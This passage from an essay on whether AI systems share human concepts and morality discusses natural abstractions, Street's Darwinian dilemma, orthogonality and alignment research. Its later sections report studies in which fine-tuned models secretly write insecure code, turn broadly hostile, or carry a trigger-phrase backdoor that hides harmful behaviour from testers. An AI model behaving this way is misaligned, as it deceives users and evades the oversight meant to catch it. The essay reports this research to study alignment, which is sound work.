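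The two hypotheses predict different results if we change the learner and leave the world alone. If "temperature" is natural, a capable learner with unfamiliar senses and goals should still find it useful. If it is only convergent, some change to the learner may lead it to use a different concept and be equally successful. The evidence could easily favour natural abstractions for temperature and convergent ones for cups.

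Other commenters disagreed about whether similarity depends on the observer. One observed that two colours can be close together in red, green and blue values but far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters of similar things, natural concepts seem to need a natural way to measure similarity. Another replied that research on natural abstractions avoids this problem by using information theory, which doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

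Both are partly right. Mediation and redundancy survive any relabelling of $X_1$ or $X_2$ that loses no information, so Alice and Bob can describe a colour in different coordinates, and neither set has to be the natural one. But the example with three coins shows that it matters a great deal which things they put into $X_1$ and which into $X_2$, so they still need a natural division into parts.

### Understanding and instructing AI systems

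If AI systems share our concepts, their reasoning will be easier to understand. A researcher who finds the representation of temperature in a network that controls a chemical plant can check whether the network has detected that a tank is overheating. If the network uses a variable with no human equivalent, the researcher may see it change without knowing what the change means. Natural latents would let researchers work out in advance which variables to look for.

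Shared concepts would also make it easier to give AI systems goals. Nobody can write down every situation that counts as harming someone, so people have to rely on the system to understand the word roughly as they do. *Convergence of abstractions* argues that if the environment largely determines which concepts a system learns, it will be easier to find the system's representation of what people value and make that its goal. The proposal's supporters say it is far from a complete safety plan. The system also has to act on the concepts it learns, since it could understand honesty and still deceive people, as a con artist does.

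Partial agreement could be more dangerous than obvious disagreement, because people might rely on it before they notice the differences. Suppose an AI system's concept of a safe bridge matches an engineer's on all but one design in 10,000. If the engineer checked a hundred designs at random, they would have a 99% chance of finding no disagreement. But suppose the system then searches a million designs for the cheapest one it classifies as safe. It will misclassify about a hundred of them. If some of those are classified as safe but leave out steel that the bridge needs, they may well be the cheapest, in which case the system will choose one of them.

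Searching harder makes this more likely, because a larger search finds more of the designs where the two concepts differ. This is why Kulveit considers the difference between natural and convergent concepts so important for AI, especially if goodness is one of the concepts we rely on. More training and greater ability should bring a system's natural concepts closer to ours wherever ours are natural too. But if its concepts are only convergent, stronger optimisation may push the system into situations where they no longer match ours, even after seeming identical for years.

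Redundancy roughly suggests where this might happen. A doctor can judge a patient's health from blood tests or from how the patient feels, and the two usually agree. When they don't, no single variable can match both, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an AI system's idea of health is the same as the doctor's. A system that tried hard enough to improve the blood test results could create many more such cases, for example by prescribing a drug that improves the results but makes the patient feel miserable.

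## Right and wrong

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people who grew up under the same conditions as hive bees. Worker bees kill their brothers, and queens kill daughters who could replace them. Darwin thought that unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering.

These people would still have a conscience. According to Darwin, any animal with strong social instincts would develop one if it became about as intelligent as we are. Hunger passes quickly and is hard to recall vividly, but an animal's attachment to its group is always there. An animal that remembered harming its group by giving in to a passing impulse would feel dissatisfied and conclude that it ought to have acted differently. So Darwin expected intelligent social animals to share the concept of wrong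 but to apply it to different things.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that "a superior bee" would want a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that people had often controlled their own numbers by killing baby girls. They disagreed about whether careful thought would lead every social animal to the same morality, or only to a more consistent version of the one it started with.

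### Street's dilemma

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) presents the best-known debunking argument against this view. The argument applies to all values, including moral ones.

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures that were drawn to danger or attacked their own young left few descendants.
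2. Realists have to say whether this influence is connected to the independent truths they believe in.
3. Suppose it isn't. Then selection has pushed our values around as wind and tides push a boat that is supposed to be going to Bermuda. The boat could arrive by luck, but most of our values are probably mistaken.
4. Suppose it is. The obvious connection is that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors to survive, as speed helped cheetahs. But there is a better explanation that doesn't mention moral truths. Parents who valued their children's lives had more surviving descendants, whether or not those lives were valuable independently of what anyone felt.
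5. Realists must therefore accept either that most of our values are probably mistaken or a poor scientific explanation of where they came from.

Street argues that reflection can't get us out of step 3 the way a compass and some steering could correct the boat's course, because we can test our values only against our other values. If selection distorted most of them, we would be testing mistaken values against other mistaken values.

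Street claims that people inherit simple tendencies, similar to a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, rather than complete moral judgements. These tendencies influence the judgements people later put into words. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that killing another man's children was called for, and our considered morality would probably be different too.

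Step 1 is open to challenge. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether morality is a product of natural selection in the way debunkers suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that even an opponent of realism could think that moral judgements come largely from independent reflection. But Street's dilemma doesn't depend on evolution, because realists face the same choice if we can fully explain our values by upbringing or religion without appealing to moral truths. The dilemma would also apply to an AI system whose moral views came from whatever its trainers rewarded.

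### Is survival good?

The philosopher David Enoch is a realist who agrees that true moral beliefs need explaining. *Enoch on The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism (Part 2)* (2010) describes his example of Bill, who has mostly true beliefs about a remote village in Nepal. We would assume that Bill had lived there or read about it, because otherwise the accuracy of his beliefs would be astonishing. Enoch can't explain true moral beliefs in this way, since he thinks moral truths don't cause anything.

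His solution, in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), is a third factor that links our beliefs to the truth. Selection gave us values that promote survival. If survival is at least somewhat good, those values tend to favour something good, even though its goodness had no influence on them.

This explanation replaces many coincidences with one. If twenty independent moral beliefs each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all twenty being true would be about one in a million. If they all depended on whether survival is good, only that would have to be true. Enoch adds that people get a lot wrong about morality, so the match between moral beliefs and moral truths isn't close enough to need a very powerful explanation.

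In *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, Lenman (2014) objects that Enoch's argument begs the question. Enoch finds it hard to deny that survival is good, but creatures that evolved to survive would find this hard to deny even if it were false. Enoch could reply that we also have to rely on our eyes when we check whether they are reliable. That is partly true, but we can also check what we see by touch.

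Another limitation of Enoch's argument is that Darwin's bees could use it too. They could say that the survival of the hive is good and that selection gave them values that promote it. They could take as much reassurance from the argument as we do, and neither side could use it to find out who was wrong about killing brothers.

### The superior bee

*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) defends Sidgwick's answer to Darwin and the principle of universal benevolence, which holds that one individual's good matters as much as any other's. We would expect natural selection to make people care about themselves, their relatives and others who might help them in return, but not about strangers they will never meet. If people accept the principle anyway, they may well have reached it by reasoning, in which case a thoughtful bee could reach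 it too.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer contrast this principle with egoism, the view that people always have most reason to do what is best for themselves, which they think evolution explains much more easily. The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that selection doesn't favour pure selfishness either. A tendency to help relatives can spread if

$$rB>C,$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the relative, and $r$ is the proportion of genes they share through recent common descent. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would give his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Since $r$ is one half for brothers and one eighth for first cousins, his genes would exactly break even.

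Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that egoism isn't exactly what selection would favour. But looking after yourself usually helps to spread your genes, while making sacrifices for strangers usually doesn't. They consider their argument persuasive but not decisive. Crisp (2025) is more sceptical of the argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reuses the original title.

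History provides some support for Singer and de Lazari-Radek. Mozi in ancient China and the Stoics in Greece both argued for concern that extends far beyond family and city. But they all started with human sympathies, so we can't tell whether reasoning alone would have led them to that view.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, identifies a more serious difficulty. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. The belief that suffering is bad is an obvious place to start, but it is also one of the easiest to explain by natural selection, because creatures that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits our preference for our own relatives, it should discredit this belief too, and we would then have nothing to count equally. But if we can defend the belief about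 suffering despite its origins, we may be able to defend favouring relatives as well.

A bee, a person and a machine could therefore all accept impartiality and still disagree about almost everything they should do.

Street's own solution is to give up independent moral truths. On the constructivist view Street outlines, what you have reason to do depends on which of your values would survive a thorough comparison with all the others. You can still be wrong, for example if you think foreigners deserve worse treatment but that view conflicts with nearly everything else you care about. On this view, the match between our values and moral truth is no coincidence, because moral truth depends on the values that selection helped to produce.

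The disadvantage of constructivism is that a perfectly consistent bee who killed her brother would be making no mistake, and neither would a perfectly consistent AI system with horrifying values. Realists can say that both are wrong, but they still have to explain how we would know that.

### Lions and parallel lines

Realists often compare ethics with mathematics. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that people who disagree about ethics may have made a mistake, like someone who adds incorrectly. We don't doubt that seven and five make twelve, even though evolution presumably gave us our ability to do arithmetic too.

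Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that arithmetic would not have helped our ancestors survive unless it gave true answers. Suppose someone sees one lion go behind a bush and another go behind a second bush, and concludes that there are no lions around. That person is less likely to survive and have children. False moral beliefs seem less likely to be dangerous in this way, provided they led to the same behaviour as true ones.

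*Morality and Mathematics* (2012), by the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, argues that the evolutionary challenge is just as serious for realism about mathematics. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, says that people miss this because they confuse truths of arithmetic with truths of logic. Let $Az$ mean that $z$ is a lion behind the first bush and $Bz$ that $z$ is a lion behind the second. If

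$$\exists x\,\forall z\,(Az\leftrightarrow z=x),\qquad \exists y\,\forall z\,(Bz\leftrightarrow z=y),\qquad \neg\exists z\,(Az\wedge Bz),$$

then

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(x\neq y\ \wedge\ \forall z\,[(Az\vee Bz)\leftrightarrow(z=x\vee z=y)]\big).$$

If there is exactly one lion behind each of two bushes, and no lion is behind both, then there is a lion behind the bushes, a different lion, and no others. This statement doesn't refer to numbers as objects. Our ancestors needed to count the lions correctly, and they could have done so even if numbers didn't exist. The fact that counting correctly helped them survive therefore doesn't explain why we would have true beliefs about abstract numbers, any more than it explains why we would have true beliefs about independent moral facts.

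This parallel holds for whether our beliefs are justified, but not for who else would share them. Any animal that lions hunt would benefit from the logic, and counting requires little more. Dedekind's theorem shows that any minds that develop an endless series of numbers will arrive at the same structure, but nothing similar forces bees and people to agree about how to treat their brothers.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, draws another contrast, between practical questions and questions like whether Euclid's parallel postulate is true. Given a line and a point not on it, Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel through the point, while hyperbolic geometry allows infinitely many. Pure mathematicians don't have to choose, because each geometry correctly describes its own kind of space. Clarke-Doane thinks most of mathematics is like this, although *Replies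 to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024) makes an exception for arithmetic.

Suppose that ethics is like geometry, and that there are two equally real properties, human wrongness and bee wrongness. Killing your brother has the first but not the second. We can accept two geometries, but you must either kill your brother or spare him, and knowing both facts doesn't settle which to do. Eklund raises a closely related problem about alternative normative concepts, such as a word that another community uses to guide action, as we use "ought", but that applies to different acts.

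### Seven rules in sixty societies

Human societies disagree with each other about right and wrong much less than people would disagree with Darwin's bees. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping the group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

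The researchers searched anthropologists' accounts of ethics in 60 societies, more than 600,000 words from over 600 sources. The societies were from different parts of the world, which reduces the chance that they copied their morals from one another. The researchers found 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of the owner.

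This result is impressive, but not every society's records mentioned all seven behaviours, and a missing mention isn't evidence that the society approved. Anthropologists may also have been more likely to write down rules that they recognised as moral. The researchers looked only for seven cooperative behaviours, so they couldn't rule out that morality includes other things, such as rules about food or sex. The rules are also very general. "Help your group" doesn't specify who belongs to the group, and "be brave" could apply to someone burning down a village as well as to someone defending one. Two societies could approve of all seven behaviours and still disagree about slavery, or about whether loyalty to a brother matters more than fairness to a stranger.

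A model from game theory shows why people might agree about property. Suppose two animals find food worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight over it loses 10 points. If they always fight and each wins half the time, they average $(4-10)/2=-3$ points. Now suppose the animal that arrives second always backs down. The first gets 4 points and the second gets 0, so an animal that arrives first half the time averages 2. No animal gains by being the only one to break this rule, because a latecomer that fights the first arrival averages −3 instead of 0.

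On these figures, the opposite rule is just as stable. If the first animal to arrive always gives way to the second, they also avoid fights and average 2 points. That rule would be impractical for things people want to keep, since every new arrival could take them. So creatures that compete for scarce things have a reason to adopt some rule about possession, but which rule depends on what they own and how they live.

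The agreement among societies is therefore good evidence that the seven rules don't depend on one culture's history, but much weaker evidence that they are true independently of human attitudes. Cooperating primates who need food, raise children slowly and have to live with their neighbours would probably approve of these rules whether or not moral truths of that kind exist. Bees cooperate too, but their colonies reproduce through a queen, so the rules that help a hive may be quite different from ours.

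Some realists identify moral goodness with something natural, such as successful cooperation. They could say that all 60 societies had discovered facts about what makes cooperation work. That is plausible, but it makes goodness depend on having others to cooperate with, so a mind that needed nobody might have little use for the concept.

### Knowing and caring

A mind can have a moral concept without being motivated by it. A historian can work out which activities an observant Jew would avoid on the Sabbath without avoiding them himself. Similarly, an AI system could accurately predict which acts people consider wrong and treat this only as a fact about people.

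In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any ultimate goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A highly intelligent system's only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and its understanding of human morality would just help it predict who would try to stop it.

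Some realists reply that anyone who truly understands that an act is wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. If someone agrees that torture is wrong but feels no reluctance to torture people, perhaps they have only learned what other people call wrong. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent system would come to understand morality and therefore care about it.

Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit considers him irrational. Bostrom says we needn't settle that, because the man could still be extremely good at achieving what he wants. A paperclip maker might likewise be irrational, or fail to understand morality in the fullest sense, and still be very good at making paperclips, and so be no less dangerous.

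Realists could instead make the psychological claim that capable minds usually start to care about suffering once they know enough about it. That could be true, but the minds we can observe were either born with some capacity for sympathy or learned from people who were. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even if there are moral facts and we know many of them, knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do.

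John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, draws a related distinction between the things people value and human values themselves. Wentworth has put the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but is less certain about the values, partly because cultures differ so much. A butcher and a vegetarian, for example, can have the same concept of a pig and a similar concept of pain, but disagree about how much the pig's pain matters compared with a sausage. An AI system could share all the concepts involved in this disagreement without taking either side.

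### From insecure code to bad advice

Language models seem to have a fairly general concept of bad behaviour, which researchers discovered partly by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

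The change depended on the assistant secretly harming someone, not just on the code being insecure. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same kind of code without becoming hostile. A later version of the work, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), reports harmful answers in as many as 50% of cases.

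Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found the same effect with other kinds of training in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time.

It might seem easier for a model to learn only to give bad medical advice than to become bad in general. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found the opposite. To produce a model that was bad only at medicine, they had to add a penalty to the training:

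$$\text{total loss}=\text{loss on bad medical advice}+\lambda D.$$

Training minimises the total. $D$ measures how much the model's answers to other questions have changed from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much those changes count. Without the penalty, training favoured the general solution, in which the model becomes generally harmful. For a change of the same size to the model, the general solution made the bad medical advice more likely than the narrow solution did. Random disturbances also degraded the general solution less. Models given different kinds of harmful training ended up with much the same internal direction for general misbehaviour.

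OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a possible reason. A pattern of activity that helped produce the harmful answers was also strong when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. In stories, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's computer is often cruel and dishonest as well. A model that has read many such stories may already represent this kind of character, so training can make that representation more active instead of building a new one. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the effect.

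These results suggest that the models group many kinds of wrongdoing together, which is encouraging if it means that training can strengthen good behaviour just as broadly. But the models could have learned this grouping from human stories and arguments about wrongdoing, so it may not reflect anything that an independent mind would find.

### Good training doesn't always spread

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own, even though advising someone else is a different task. It also helped to train them on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how it wants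 Claude to act and why.

Training models more directly, on cases that closely resembled the test, was less successful. It improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. The models may have learned how to respond to that kind of case without learning a more general reason for the response.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts. This seems hard to reconcile with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour almost everywhere.

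One possible explanation is that the two kinds of training require different amounts of change. A model that usually behaves well has to change a lot to sabotage its users willingly, and the easiest change may be to adopt a different character. If it misbehaves only in a few unusual situations, training can often correct its behaviour there without changing the rest. Training that explains why an action is wrong may generalise better because the same reasons apply to many situations. Nobody has established this, and the experiments used different models and tests.

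Betley and colleagues also showed that good behaviour can be misleading. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model gave harmful answers to their main questions less than 0.1% of the time without the phrase and about 50% of the time with it. Someone who didn't know the phrase could have tested the model extensively and concluded that it was safe.

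None of these experiments can show what an independent mind would think about right and wrong. The models had learned from human moral writing, and their trainers had then rewarded answers that people approved of.

A moral counterpart of AlphaZero would be a population of agents that had to live together but had never been trained on human text. If they developed rules against breaking promises, this would be better evidence that such rules don't depend on human history. The rules might still depend on the researchers' choices about what the agents needed, how they reproduced and whether they could survive alone. A simulation with one queen and thousands of sterile workers might produce the morality Darwin imagined for people raised like hive bees, in which sisters would think it a duty to kill their brothers.

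### When the machine disagrees

An AI system that cares about the same things as people do, but gives them slightly different weights, can make decisions that people would regret. Suppose a government scores plans from 0 to 12 on how much prosperity they create and how fairly they share it. People give prosperity a weight of 0.4 and fairness 0.6, while the AI system gives each a weight of 0.5.

| Plan | Prosperity | Fairness | People's total | AI system's total |
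|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reform | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Larger reform | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extreme plan | 12 | 0 | 4.8 | 6 |

If only the two reforms are available, people and the system agree exactly, but they disagree once someone thinks of the extreme plan. As with the search for the cheapest safe bridge, considering more plans makes disagreement more likely, so years of agreement about ordinary decisions may be weak evidence of what would happen if the system took over the whole job. How much to hand over therefore depends partly on Jan Kulveit's question of whether goodness is a natural abstraction or only a convergent one.

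The system might, however, be right. People once widely accepted slavery, and a wiser adviser would have disagreed with them. Someone who believes in independent moral truths should therefore take an intelligent system's disagreement seriously. But Street's dilemma applies to the system too. We would need some reason to think its training had led it towards the truth and not just towards what its trainers rewarded, and skill at mathematics or planning wouldn't provide one.

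On Street's constructivist view, the system's values have no special authority over ours. The system could still help us by pointing out that two of our values conflict, or that a policy we like will hurt people we care about. We could check either claim against our own values and the evidence. That is a good reason to use such systems as advisers before giving them decisions we couldn't reverse.
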